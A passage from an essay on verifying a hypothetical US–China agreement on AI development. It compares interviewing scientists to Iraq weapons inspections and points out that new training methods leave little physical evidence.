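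Their answers would often be harder to confirm, though. Weapons programmes buy unusual materials, and inspectors can trace the purchases or take samples from the buildings. A large training run leaves comparable evidence in chips and electricity bills, but a new training method may leave only a few lines of code. If a researcher falsely says that she has stopped working on a banned method, inspectors may find nothing like the missing bacterial nutrient to show that she is lying.

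Iraq had also lost a war and faced sanctions and the threat of another war, yet it still limited the interviews for years. The United States and China would have to accept inspections voluntarily, and either could leave the agreement if it objected to the questions. Each would also suspect the other's inspectors of using interviews to learn its methods, since a conversation detailed enough to expose a secret project could also reveal how the project works.

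The right to interview scientists abroad would be especially hard to obtain. Unless a treaty overrode China's reported travel restrictions, the government being inspected could decide which witnesses left the country and which relatives could go with them.
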